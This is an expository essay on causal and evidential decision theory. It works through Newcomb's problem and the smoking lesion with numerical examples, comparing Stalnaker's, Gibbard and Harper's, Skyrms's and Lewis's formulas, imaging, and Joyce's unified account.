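### Newcomb's problem and an inherited disease

The philosophical literature starts with a different puzzle, which the physicist William Newcomb invented and Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted that she would take both.

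| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each column, so it dominates, but Jeffrey's conditional expected utility favours taking one. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) works out the figures for a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. If she values only money, taking one box has the higher conditional expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent.

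Nozick reported that almost everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they split about evenly over what it was. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0 per cent took both boxes and 31.2 per cent took one.

Nozick also gave a medical example closer to the smoking case. A man doesn't know which of two men was his father. One of them carried the gene for a fatal disease, and people who inherit it tend to choose the academic life. The son would rather be an academic than an athlete, but choosing to be an academic would be evidence that he has the disease. Nozick argued that he should follow his preference, since his career can't change who his father was. On this view, Savage's unrestricted dominance reasoning fails when the act influences the state, and Jeffrey's conditional expected utility fails when the act is only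 a sign of it.

Nozick wasn't fully satisfied with the example. Someone who prefers the academic life seems to have the evidence already, so becoming an athlete despite that preference wouldn't make the disease less likely. Defenders of EDT later developed this thought into the "tickle defence", according to which an agent who notices her own inclination learns nothing more from her act.

### Smoking as a decision problem

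Robert Stalnaker seems to have been the first to turn Fisher's hypothesis into a decision problem, in a letter of 21 May 1972 that he later published as *Letter to David Lewis* (Stalnaker 1980), though others may have discussed such a case earlier. He imagines a man deciding whether to smoke, who thinks two explanations of the correlation with cancer equally likely. One is that a genetic disposition to cancer goes along with a genetic tendency to the nervous temperament that inclines people to smoke. The other is that smoking causes cancer in some cases. The standard smoking lesion problem leaves out the second explanation, so the agent is sure that smoking is harmless.

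The case for smoking is then the dominance argument, since her choice does not affect whether she has the lesion. Stalnaker wrote that "only an ostrich" would count the evidence an act provides as a reason for or against it. If she abstains to get better evidence about her health, she gives up something she enjoys and her health is no better.

The case for abstaining is that abstainers do better on average, with a utility of 70 in the shared example compared with 30 for smokers. A defender of smoking can reply that the two groups differ, because 80 per cent of the smokers have the lesion and only 30 per cent of the abstainers do. Smokers are better off than abstainers both among people with the lesion and among people without it.

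The same exchange occurs over Newcomb's problem, where people who take one box end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists reply that the problem is unusual and rewards irrationality.

The case for abstaining seems stronger if the correlation is perfect. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Smoking Lesion* asks us to suppose that everyone who ever smoked had the lesion and nobody who abstained did, including people who knew all about the lesion. The agent then seems to be choosing between cancer and health. Howard Sobel, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rejects the parallel argument about a perfect predictor. A person who takes one box is certain to get the million, but she would still have had $1,000 more if she had taken both. Similarly, a healthy abstainer would still have been healthy, and better off by 10, if she had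 smoked.

### Taking one box and smoking

Some people would take one box in Newcomb's problem but would smoke in the lesion problem. Another commenter on the same post explains the difference by what causes each state. The predictor leaves the box empty because the agent is disposed to take both boxes. In the lesion problem, the disposition to smoke is harmless and only shares a cause with the disease.

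The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise on which a rational person who expects to face Newcomb's problem should train herself to take only one box, because the predictor will then fill it. CDT can recommend this training and still hold that, once the predictor has acted, taking both boxes is rational. In the smoking case, training herself to dislike cigarettes would not change an inborn lesion.

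The commenters who think the cases are alike similarly argue that when the agent stands in front of the boxes, her earlier disposition is as far beyond her control as the lesion. To bring out the resemblance, one of them changes Newcomb's problem so that the hidden state causes the choice, as the lesion does. The predictor first decides whether to provide the million, then installs a device that subtly influences the agent to take one box if the million is there and both if it isn't. Anyone who would take one box in this version but smoke in the lesion problem can't defend the difference by saying that the hidden state depends on the agent's disposition.

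I suspect the intuitions also differ because a lesion is easier to imagine than a near-perfect predictor, and because readers may assume that the statistics apply less well to a smoker who deliberates.

### Replacing the conditional probability

Stalnaker thought that the only rational choice in Newcomb's problem was to take both boxes, but he didn't want to give up expected utility. He proposed a different way to calculate it. Instead of P(*s* | *a*), the probability of the state given the act, the agent should use the probability of the conditional "if I did *a*, the state would be *s*". A common way to write this conditional is *a* □→ *s*. The value of an act is then

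Σ P(*a* □→ *s*) × U(*a*, *s*), summed over the states *s*.

If the lesion is inborn, smoking wouldn't give it to her or take it away. "If she smoked, she would have the lesion" is therefore true exactly when she has it, so its probability is P(L) = 0.5. "If she abstained, she would have the lesion" has the same probability for the same reason. The value of smoking is then 60 and the value of abstaining is 50, the same as on Savage's formula.

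On this view, the agent still uses conditional probabilities to work out what to believe after she has decided. Once she has decided to smoke, she should be 80 per cent confident that she has the lesion. Stalnaker makes the same point about Newcomb's problem, where someone who has rationally taken both boxes should bet that she won't get the million. Choosing otherwise would have changed the fair betting odds but not the contents of the box.

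The formula also handles the man who is unsure what causes what. Suppose the smoker gives probability *q* to the hypothesis that smoking causes the lesion, raising its probability from 0.3 to 0.8, and 1 − *q* to the hypothesis that the lesion is inborn, with a probability of 0.5. Then

P(S □→ L) = 0.8*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) = 0.5 + 0.3*q*, and

P(not-S □→ L) = 0.3*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) = 0.5 − 0.2*q*.

Smoking is worth 60 − 30*q* and abstaining is worth 50 + 20*q*. If she thinks the two hypotheses equally likely, as Stalnaker's man does, smoking is worth 45 and abstaining 60, so she should abstain. She should smoke only if *q* is below 0.2. Conditional expected utility is 30 for smoking and 70 for abstaining, whatever the value of *q*.

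### Gibbard and Harper's two quantities

Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal and brought it to a wider audience. Gibbard and Harper (1976), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, circulated it as a discussion paper, and the published version followed in 1978. They start from the idea that someone facing a major decision should ask of each act what would happen if he performed it. Writing D(*a*, *s*) for the desirability of a fully specified outcome, they define two quantities for an act:

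V(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × D(*a*, *s*)

U(*a*) = Σ P(*a* □→ *s*) × D(*a*, *s*).

V is Jeffrey's desirability, the value of the act as news, and U measures how effective the act is in getting what the agent wants. Gibbard and Harper argue that U is the genuine expected utility. U and V rank the acts differently if the lesion is inborn. If smoking causes the lesion, P(S □→ L) is 0.8 and P(not-S □→ L) is 0.3, so U is 30 for smoking and 70 for not smoking, the same as V.

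U gives the same answers as Savage's formula when the states are response patterns, but to calculate U the agent needs only the total probability of the patterns in which an act leads to the lesion, not the probability of each pattern.

When she evaluates the counterfactuals, she must not reason from a supposed act back to its causes, as people sometimes do. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man who is obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep. We might say that if he had got up at 6 a.m. instead of 8, he would have gone to bed at 10 p.m. rather than midnight. A smoker who reasoned like this might say that if she smoked, it would be because she had the lesion. U would then move towards V, and the distinction between them would be lost.

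The rainy day example in *An argument against some causal decision theories* shows why reasoning backwards would be a bad way to deliberate. Someone wants to go for a walk only if it is dry, and it is raining heavily. He may conclude that if he went out it would be dry, since he would only go out in dry weather. That would give him a strong reason to go out in the rain. Gibbard and Harper can avoid this by stipulating that their counterfactuals hold the past fixed. *Two-boxing is irrational* accepts this stipulation, even though it concludes that taking both boxes is a mistake. But the weights then no longer depend on what an English speaker would naturally mean by "if".

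### When neither counterfactual is true

For smoking, the two weights are P(S □→ L) and P(S □→ not-L). The two counterfactuals can't both be true, so the weights sum to the probability that one of them is true. The sum is 1 only if the agent is certain that one of them is true. The principle that one of any such pair must be true is called conditional excluded middle.

On Stalnaker's theory of conditionals, "if she smoked, she would have the lesion" is true when she has the lesion in the nearest world where she smokes, the one most like the actual world. She either has the lesion in that world or doesn't, so either this counterfactual or "if she smoked, she would not have the lesion" is true. David Lewis denied that there is always a single nearest world. Roughly, he held that the first counterfactual is true only if she has the lesion in *all* the nearest worlds where she smokes. If she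 has it in some and not in others, both counterfactuals are false.

Chance produces cases of this kind. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.5 to the hypothesis that the lesion is inborn and half the population has it. She gives the other 0.5 to the hypothesis that nobody is born with the lesion and abstainers never get it, but smoking produces it with a chance of 0.8, and nothing about her or her surroundings settles the result in advance. If the second hypothesis is true, it is false that she would get the lesion if she smoked, and also false that she would not get it if she smoked.

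| Counterfactual | Contribution if inborn | Contribution if chancy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| If she smoked, lesion | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| If she smoked, no lesion | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| If she abstained, lesion | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| If she abstained, no lesion | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The weights for smoking sum to 0.5 and those for abstaining sum to 1. The formula gives smoking 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 110 = 30 and abstaining 0.75 × 100 = 75. This ranking fails the constant-shift test. Subtracting 110 from every utility lowers the value of smoking by 55, to −25, and the value of abstaining by 110, to −35, so smoking now ranks higher.

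*Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, by Gallow, gives a simpler example. Someone offers to sell you a $1 bet on a coin toss for $100, so if you accept, you will lose either $99 or $100. If it is false that you would lose $99 and false that you would lose $100, both weights are zero, so the bet's expected utility is zero and the theory permits you to accept it.

Dividing each act's weights by their sum doesn't solve the problem. In Gallow's example the sum is zero, so division is impossible. In the smoker's case, division would give weights of 0.5 and 0.5 for smoking, and a value of 60. But smoking has that value if the lesion is certainly inborn, so the division ignores the chancy hypothesis, on which smoking does harm.

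This can reverse the advice. Take the agent who thought it equally likely that the lesion is inborn and that smoking raises its probability from 0.3 to 0.8, and suppose that, on the second hypothesis, both probabilities are chances whose outcomes nothing settles in advance. Each of the four counterfactuals then has a weight of 0.25, so the weights for each act sum to 0.5. Smoking gets 30 and abstaining 25, or 60 and 50 after dividing by 0.5. The ranking passes the constant-shift test because the two sums are equal. But she should abstain, as the earlier values of 45 for smoking and 60 for abstaining indicated, because there is an even chance that smoking makes cancer much more likely.

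### Indeterminate conditionals and counterfactual chances

Stalnaker replies that in such cases the conditionals are indeterminate rather than false, because several worlds are equally good candidates for the nearest one. Whichever world we choose, either "she would have the lesion" or "she would not" is true. The statement that one *or* the other is true therefore holds on every choice, which preserves conditional excluded middle. Philosophers call this method of dealing with indeterminacy supervaluation.

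Gallow points out that this doesn't fix the expected utility formula. The formula uses the probability of each conditional separately, and a disjunction can be certainly true even though neither half is determinately true. If the agent's probability for a conditional is her confidence that it is determinately true, the chancy hypothesis still contributes nothing to either weight. Stalnaker's formula requires the stronger assumption that, for each act, there is a particular outcome that would result.

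A defender could say that an agent may be partly confident in an indeterminate conditional. If the mechanism is chancy, the agent might give 0.8 to "if she smoked, she would have the lesion" and 0.2 to "if she smoked, she would not have the lesion", so her weights would sum to one. But she would need a reason to choose these weights rather than, say, 0.5 and 0.5, and the obvious reason is that 0.8 is the chance of the lesion if she smokes.

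She can use that chance directly. Even if it is false that she would get the lesion and false that she wouldn't, it may be true that *if she smoked, her chance of getting it would be 0.8*. The weight of a state is then its expected chance:

w(*a*, *s*) = Σ *x* × P(*a* □→ the chance of *s* is *x*), summed over the possible chances *x*.

In the example where only smoking is chancy, the chance of the lesion if she smokes would be 1 with probability 0.25, because she may have been born with it. It would be 0 with probability 0.25 and 0.8 with probability 0.5. The weight on the lesion is therefore 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65, and the weight on its absence is 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35. The weights sum to one. Smoking is worth 0.65 × 10 + 0.35 × 110 = 45, and abstaining is worth 75. Subtracting 110 from every utility changes these values to −65 and −35, so abstaining is still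 better by 30.

Lewis took this approach in 1981, when he built counterfactuals about chances into his dependency hypotheses, which fully specify how the things an agent cares about depend on her act. The approach still requires that, for each act, there is one set of chances that would hold. Gallow reads Lewis as having had misgivings about this requirement, since it is a special case of the conditional excluded middle, which Lewis had rejected. "If she smoked" leaves open how much she would smoke. Suppose the chance of the lesion would be 0.4 with five cigarettes a day and 0.8 with twenty, and worlds of both kinds are equally near. Then "if she smoked, the chance would be 0.4" and "if she smoked, the chance would be 0.8" are both false, and the weights again sum to less than one.

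## 1976 to 1982: averaging over what the act cannot change

Gibbard and Harper's weights can sum to less than one because their formula depends on what would happen if the agent smoked, and that question may have no single true answer. Brian Skyrms (1980) and David Lewis (1981) found a method that doesn't need one. The agent lists hypotheses about whatever her act can't influence, keeps her present probabilities for them, and uses conditional probabilities only within each hypothesis. In 1976, Lewis had also described imaging, a way of revising probabilities that moves probability from one world to another without any division. Both methods give CDT weights that sum to one for each act.

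### Conditioning inside each hypothesis

Skyrms separates the factors that the agent's act may influence from those it can't. Let K be a full specification of the factors outside her influence, and C a specification of the factors within it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his formula, the K-expectation of an act *a*, as

EU(*a*) = Σ P(K) × [Σ P(C | K and *a*) × U(C and K and *a*)],

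where the outer sum runs over the hypotheses K and the inner sum over the specifications C. The part in square brackets is Jeffrey's conditional expected utility, calculated as if the agent knew that K was true. She does this for each K in turn and then averages the results. Since K, C and *a* together make up a world *w*, we can also write the formula as the sum of P(K) × P(*w* | K and *a*) × U(*w*).

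If the lesion is inborn, the smoker needs two hypotheses, "lesion" and "no lesion", each with probability 0.5. Smoking is worth 10 with the lesion and 110 without it, so its K-expectation is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 110 = 60. For abstaining it is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50. Within each hypothesis K, the probabilities conditional on K and *a* sum to one, so K contributes a total weight of P(K), and these weights also sum to one. The agent must think she might perform *a* under every hypothesis to which she gives positive probability, since otherwise P(K and *a*) is zero for some such K and she can't condition on it.

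The inner sum made no difference there, because the lesion and the act together determine the outcome. It matters for the agent whose counterfactual weights summed to only 0.5. She gave probability 0.25 to an inborn lesion, 0.25 to being born without one, and 0.5 to the hypothesis that smoking produces the lesion with a chance of 0.8 while abstainers never get it. Under the last hypothesis, smoking is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 110 = 30. The K-expectation of smoking is therefore 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 110 + 0.5 × 30 = 45, and that of abstaining is 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 75. Expected chances gave the same values, but she has not had to say which outcome smoking *would* have.

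She can also allow for not knowing how much she would smoke. Suppose the chance of the lesion is 0.4 with five cigarettes a day and 0.8 with twenty, and she thinks the two amounts are equally likely if she smokes. Then the weight on the lesion is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the weight on its absence is 0.4. If she can choose the amount, she would do better to compare five and twenty as separate acts.

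### The two divisors

EDT and CDT can both start from the smoker's table of four worlds, and the difference between them comes down to what they divide by. For a world *w* in which K is true and she performs *a*, the CDT weight is

P(K) × P(*w* | K and *a*) = P(K) × P(*w*) / P(K and *a*) = P(*w*) / P(*a* | K).

EDT weights the same world by P(*w*) / P(*a*), dividing by the probability of the act, whereas CDT divides by the probability of the act given the hypothesis. In the inborn case, 64 per cent of people with the lesion smoke, compared with 16 per cent of people without it.

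| World | Probability | EDT divides by | EDT weight | CDT divides by | CDT weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S and L | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.5 |
| S and not-L | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| not-S and L | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| not-S and not-L | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.5 |

EDT multiplies the probabilities of both smoking worlds by 2.5, so the world with the lesion remains four times as probable as the one without it. CDT multiplies the probability of the world with the lesion by about 1.6 and that of the world without it by 6.25, to compensate for how few people without the lesion smoke. Pollsters similarly give each young respondent more weight when few young people answer a survey. Pearl's later formula for interventions, in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, has a divisor of the same form.

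P(S) is an average of the CDT divisors, since 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.4. So if the act is equally likely under every K, all the divisors are the same and the two theories agree. We can also write EDT's value as a sum over the same hypotheses. EDT weights the value of smoking under K by P(K | S), whereas CDT weights it by P(K), so the two can differ only if the act is evidence about K.

It doesn't take much evidence for the advice to differ. Lewis, in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, considers an agent who can take a small good worth *g*. Taking it does nothing to bring about an evil that would cost her *e*, but it is a sign that the evil is coming. EDT tells her to decline if

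P(evil | she takes the good) − P(evil | she declines it) > *g*/*e*.

For the smoker *g*/*e* is 10/100, or 0.1, and the difference in probability is 0.5. Lesion rates of 56 per cent among smokers and 45 per cent among abstainers would still be enough for EDT to advise against smoking, because the difference of 0.11 exceeds 0.1. Lewis wanted to show that the case against EDT doesn't depend on Newcomb's nearly infallible predictor, which some philosophers had dismissed as far-fetched. Anyone who likes eating eggs or smoking, and believes that the habit is a mild symptom of something bad, could face the same problem.

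### What belongs in K

Skyrms's formula can give the wrong answer if the agent puts the wrong things in K. If smoking causes the lesion but she uses "lesion" and "no lesion" as her hypotheses, with probability 0.5 each, she again gets 60 for smoking and 50 for abstaining, which repeats the dominance fallacy. Because her act influences the lesion, it belongs in C. Her K should contain only the hypothesis that smoking raises the chance of the lesion from 0.3 to 0.8, with probability 1. The K-expectations are then 30 for smoking and 70 for abstaining. With only one K, P(S | K) equals P(S), and Skyrms's formula reduces to Jeffrey's.

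She can make the opposite mistake when the lesion is inborn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Newcomb's problem with the states "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". The smoker might similarly ask whether her act will *match* her condition, where smoking with the lesion and abstaining without it count as matches. The probability of a match is 0.32 + 0.42 = 0.74. If she treats that probability as fixed, smoking is worth 0.74 × 10 + 0.26 × 110 = 36 and abstaining is worth 0.74 × 100 + 0.26 × 0 = 74, so she abstains, as EDT recommends. But her act affects whether there is a match. If she has the lesion, smoking produces a match and abstaining prevents one.

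Lewis pointed out a more extreme case, in which the states group worlds by their value. Suppose smoking causes the lesion and this agent doesn't enjoy smoking, so she cares only about avoiding cancer. Her states are "the outcome is worth 100" and "the outcome is worth 0", with probability 0.5 each. Both acts are then worth 50, because each state fixes the outcome's value whichever act she chooses. With the right K, smoking is worth 20 and abstaining 70.

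To rule out such choices, Lewis required the states to be dependency hypotheses, each of which fully specifies how the outcomes that matter to the agent depend on her act. His example is whether his cat Bruce will purr. He can brush Bruce, stroke him or leave him alone, and Bruce may purr loudly, softly or not at all. Each hypothesis assigns one of these three results to each of the three acts, so there are 27 hypotheses, some of them very unlikely. Under one, Bruce purrs if Lewis brushes or strokes him and is silent if Lewis leaves him alone. Under another, Bruce is silent whatever Lewis does. The counterfactual "if I leave Bruce alone, he won't purr" is true under both, so we need the whole pattern of counterfactuals to tell whether the purring depends on what Lewis does.

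These patterns closely resemble the response patterns that Savage's formula required, but Lewis also allows hypotheses about chances. Like Gibbard and Harper, he excludes counterfactuals based on reasoning backwards from an act to its cause.

Skyrms's description of K as the factors outside the agent's influence allows two readings, and Lewis argued for the broader one. On the narrow reading, the factors are particular things such as lesions and genes. But an agent may not know whether she can influence a lesion, and so may not know whether to include it. On the broad reading, the hypotheses already specify which of these things she can influence, how strongly, and in which direction. She can't rationally think that her act influences those facts. These facts may also depend on the laws of nature, so someone who knew every lesion and gene could still be unsure which hypothesis was true.

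The smoker example shows how the broad reading works. The smoker gives equal probability to the hypothesis that the lesion is inborn and the hypothesis that smoking raises its chance from 0.3 to 0.8.

| Hypothesis K | P(K) | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inborn, and she has the lesion | 0.25 | 10 | 0 |
| Inborn, and she lacks it | 0.25 | 110 | 100 |
| Smoking raises the chance from 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.50 | 30 | 70 |

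Smoking has a K-expectation of 2.5 + 27.5 + 15 = 45 and abstaining has a K-expectation of 0 + 25 + 35 = 60, so she should abstain. Stalnaker's formula gives the same values.

### Imaging

We can also derive causal weights by asking where the probability of the excluded worlds should go. When the agent supposes that she smokes, she excludes the abstaining worlds, which have a total probability of 0.6. That 0.6 has to move to the smoking worlds so that the probabilities still sum to one.

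We can suppose something in two ways, which change our probabilities differently. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the example of Nazi Germany having nuclear weapons in 1944. If we suppose that it *did* have them, we keep our knowledge that Hitler never used any, and infer that something such as sabotage must have stopped him. If we suppose that it *had* had them, we conclude that he would probably have used them and might have won the war. Conditional probabilities express the first kind of supposition, and imaging is one way to express the second.

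In its basic form, each world where the act isn't done sends all its probability to the nearest world where it is. If the lesion is inborn, the nearest smoking world to one where she abstains with the lesion is one where she smokes with the lesion. The 0.18 from "not-S and L" therefore moves to "S and L", and the 0.42 from "not-S and not-L" moves to "S and not-L". The weights for smoking are

0.32 + 0.18 = 0.5 with the lesion, and 0.08 + 0.42 = 0.5 without it.

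For abstaining, 0.32 and 0.08 move in the other direction and again give 0.5 and 0.5. The weights sum to one without any division, because the agent only moves probability between worlds and the total doesn't change.

Conditioning can also be described as a transfer. As Pearl explains in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, it moves all the excluded probability to the remaining worlds in proportion to what they already have. The smoking worlds stand at 4 to 1, so 0.48 of the 0.6 goes to the world with the lesion and 0.12 to the world without it, which gives the EDT weights of 0.8 and 0.2. But only 0.18 of the excluded probability came from a world with the lesion, so the other 0.30 of that 0.48 came from a world without it. This makes sense if she is learning that she smokes, since smokers usually have the lesion, but not as an account of what smoking would do to an abstainer born without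 it. Pearl's own example is a barometer. We learn something about the coming storm by reading it, but not by forcing the needle to the same position.

Sometimes it isn't plausible to send all of a world's probability to one place. If smoking causes the lesion, some abstainers without it would develop it if they smoked and others wouldn't. General imaging lets a world spread its probability over several others. Writing *t*(*w*, *v*) for the share of world *w*'s probability that goes to world *v*, the new probability of *v* is

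P*ᵃ*(*v*) = Σ P(*w*) × *t*(*w*, *v*), summed over all worlds *w*,

where each world's shares sum to one and go only to worlds where *a* is done. Lewis calls such an image "blurred".

The shares come from the response patterns in Savage's version of the case. Half the population would have the lesion only if they smoked, and a fifth would lack it whatever they did. So of the 0.42 who abstain and don't have the lesion, five-sevenths would have it if they smoked. This moves 0.30 of the weight to "S and L" and 0.12 to "S and not-L". The 0.18 who abstain and have the lesion would still have it if they smoked, so their weight also moves to "S and L". The new weights are 0.32 + 0.18 + 0.30 = 0.8 and 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.2, the same as from conditioning. As before, 0.30 moves from not-L to L, but here the move is correct, because smoking would give those people the lesion.

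In *Four Approaches to Supposition*, Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2022) compare these methods with rules for changing beliefs that don't come in degrees. They take their results to support the often repeated claim that conditioning is the probabilistic counterpart of *revision*, and imaging is the counterpart of *update*. Roughly, people revise their beliefs when they learn more about a world that has stayed the same, and update them when the world has changed.

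### Why imaging preserves mixtures

Suppose two doctors disagree about the smoker. Dr A is sure the smoker has the lesion and gives a probability of 0.64 to her smoking. Dr B is sure the smoker doesn't have it and gives 0.16. If they average their opinions, they get 0.32, 0.08, 0.18 and 0.42, the four probabilities in the smoker's table.

Now both doctors suppose that she smokes. If each conditions separately, A is still certain of the lesion and B is still certain that it is absent, so their new opinions average 0.5. But if they average first and then condition, the result is 0.8. Imaging gives 0.5 in either order, because it leaves A's probability for the lesion at 1, B's at 0, and their averaged opinion at 0.5.

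A weighted average of probability distributions is called a mixture, and a method preserves mixtures if revising the mixture gives the same result as mixing the revised distributions. In symbols, if R is the mixture *x*P + (1 − *x*)Q, then for imaging on *a*

R*ᵃ* = *x*P*ᵃ* + (1 − *x*)Q*ᵃ*.

Conditioning changes the weight on P from *x* to *x*P(*a*) / R(*a*). Each doctor who conditions alone divides by his own probability that she will smoke, 0.64 or 0.16, whereas the averaged opinion is divided by 0.4. A's share of the average rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.64 / 0.4 = 0.8 because A had thought smoking more likely. Imaging has no such divisor. It moves fixed shares of each world's probability, so doubling a world's probability doubles every amount moved from it.

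Peter Gärdenfors established the connection between imaging and mixtures in *Imaging and conditionalization* (1982). When the number of worlds is finite, general imaging is also the *only* kind of method that preserves mixtures. Any distribution over the worlds is a mixture of extreme opinions, each of which assigns probability 1 to a single world. What a mixture-preserving method does to these extreme opinions therefore determines what it does to every distribution. Any rule that turns certainty in one world into a distribution over worlds where *a* is done is a set of shares, as used in general imaging. Conditioning on smoking gives no answer for someone who is certain that she is in an abstaining world, because her probability of smoking is zero.

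The doctors' example has the same structure as CDT's formula, with A and B in place of the hypotheses K. The CDT agent conditions on her act separately under each hypothesis, then averages the results using the original weights. The EDT agent averages first and then conditions, which gives more weight to the hypotheses that made her act more likely. An agent who thinks her act can't influence K may well wonder why those hypotheses should count for more when she is deciding what to do.

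The two methods are still related, however. *A Characterization of Imaging in Terms of Popper Functions* (2000) proves that imaging on a proposition is always equivalent to conditioning on some stronger proposition. The proof uses Popper functions, which take conditional probabilities as basic and so allow conditioning on propositions of probability zero. For the smoker, the stronger proposition might be "I smoke because a coin toss made me". It entails that she smokes but is not evidence of the lesion, so her probability for the lesion remains 0.5.

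### When the versions agree

Imaging and Skyrms's formula give the same weights if probability never leaves the hypothesis it started in. Suppose the worlds in K where the agent doesn't do *a* send their probability to the worlds in K where she does, in proportion to what those worlds already have. A world *w* in K then ends up with

P(*w*) + [P(K) − P(K and *a*)] × P(*w*) / P(K and *a*) = P(*w*) / P(*a* | K),

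which is the CDT weight from before. So moving probability within each K and dividing by P(*a* | K) are the same operation.

Lewis's formula can also be linked to Gibbard and Harper's in a few steps. Lewis supposes that every K fixes one definite result for each act. Given K and *a*, a state *s* then has probability one if "if she did *a*, the state would be *s*" is true under K, and zero otherwise. The sum of P(K) × P(*s* | K and *a*) therefore adds up the probabilities of the hypotheses on which that counterfactual is true, which gives P(*a* □→ *s*). If some results are a matter of chance, Lewis uses counterfactuals about chances instead and gets the corresponding result.

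According to Rabinowicz's *Letters from Long Ago*, Lewis argued in 1981 that his version of causal decision theory differed relatively little from those of Gibbard and Harper, Skyrms, and Jordan Howard Sobel. Sobel's version used general imaging, in which each world has "tendencies" towards others. Armendt also thinks the four versions are very much alike in spirit, but regards their differences as philosophically significant.

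Rabinowicz found a serious problem. Centring is the seemingly obvious requirement that if the agent already smokes in some world, supposing that she smokes should leave that world's probability where it is. So if centring holds, a world whose probability is spread over several smoking worlds can't itself be a smoking world. If a hypothesis is the set of all worlds that spread their probability in the same way, then "smoking gives a 0.8 chance of the lesion" contains no world where she smokes. Lewis couldn't accept this, because he had assumed that every act is compatible with every hypothesis. He replied that he rejected centring for imaging, though he accepted it for counterfactuals. In this example, his view implies that even when she smokes and gets the lesion in a world, a fifth of that world's probability moves to worlds where she smokes and doesn't get it.

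This can affect the value of an act if the agent has inside information about chance. Suppose she is certain that smoking gives a 0.8 chance of the lesion, but a fortune-teller with an impressive record has told her she will be unlucky. Her probability of the lesion given that she smokes is now 0.9, and her probability of smoking is 0.4.

| Version | Weight on the lesion if she smokes | Value of smoking |
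|---|---|---|
| Expected chance, or imaging without centring | 0.8 | 30 |
| Imaging with centring | 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.84 | 26 |
| Conditioning inside K | 0.9 | 20 |

If abstaining were worth 25, she should abstain according to the last row and smoke according to the other two. All three sets of weights sum to one, so the constant-shift test doesn't distinguish between them. The case is peculiar, and without the fortune-teller all three would give 0.8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly says only that the versions make equivalent recommendations when a case meets their background assumptions.

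James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) brought EDT and CDT under one formula. Write P(*w* ‖ *a*) for the probability of a world on the supposition that the agent does *a*, without yet saying which kind of supposition is meant. The value of the act is then

V(*a*) = Σ P(*w* ‖ *a*) × U(*w*).

This is EDT if we suppose the act by conditioning, and CDT if we suppose it by imaging. In both cases P(· ‖ *a*) is a probability distribution that gives *a* a probability of one, so the weights sum to one automatically. Joyce also proved a general representation theorem that derives probabilities and utilities from preferences that meet certain conditions. The theorem yields either theory, depending on how one interprets the probabilities.

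His approach also keeps the choice of partition from affecting the result. In later work he gave a version of CDT in which the agent images on the act before grouping the worlds. The smoker who asked whether her act would match her condition had got 36 for smoking and 74 for abstaining. After imaging on smoking, a match has probability 0.5 instead of 0.74, because only the people with the lesion match. Smoking is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 110 = 60. After imaging on abstaining, the people without the lesion match, so abstaining is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. She still needs causal judgements, but she uses them in the imaging rather than in listing the states.

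### The charge of circularity

A critic may object that CDT gives the causal answer only because its user has already supplied it. The smoker has to know what she can't influence before she can list the hypotheses K. Imaging requires her to know which smoking world is nearest, and calling a world "nearest" doesn't settle whether the lesion is held fixed. Because smoking usually goes with the lesion, she might think a smoking world with the lesion is closer to her own than one without it. If enough probability moves between lesion and no-lesion worlds in this way, imaging gives EDT's 0.8 and 0.2 even though the lesion is inborn. Pearl complains that the imaging literature leaves the choice of nearest worlds almost unconstrained, and his causal graphs were partly an attempt to constrain it. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, which adopts Lewis's framework, says openly that Lewis builds causation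 into the states.

Evidential theorists see this as a serious drawback. They can define probabilistic independence in one line, whereas philosophers have argued about causation for centuries. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* quotes Bertrand Russell's wish to expel the word "cause" from philosophy. Jeffrey preferred to leave causal relations out of his principles for the sake of economy.

Lewis denied that there was a circle. He thought he could explain which counterfactuals matter without mentioning causes, and then explain causation in terms of those counterfactuals. On his account, similarity between worlds depends on how far they match in particular facts and how well one conforms to the laws of the other. The nearest world in which the smoker smokes matches the actual one until about the time of her choice, then departs from it just enough for her to smoke. If she was born without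 the lesion, she doesn't have it in that world either. The account of similarity therefore determines which facts she has to hold fixed.

This reply depends on a larger programme, in which Lewis tried to base laws, counterfactuals and causation on the pattern of particular facts in the world. He admitted that chance was the "one big bad bug" in it. If the chances depend on the whole pattern of events, there may be some chance of a different pattern that would have made the chances themselves different. Since his dependency hypotheses are partly about chances, he couldn't claim to have removed every unexplained notion from decision theory.

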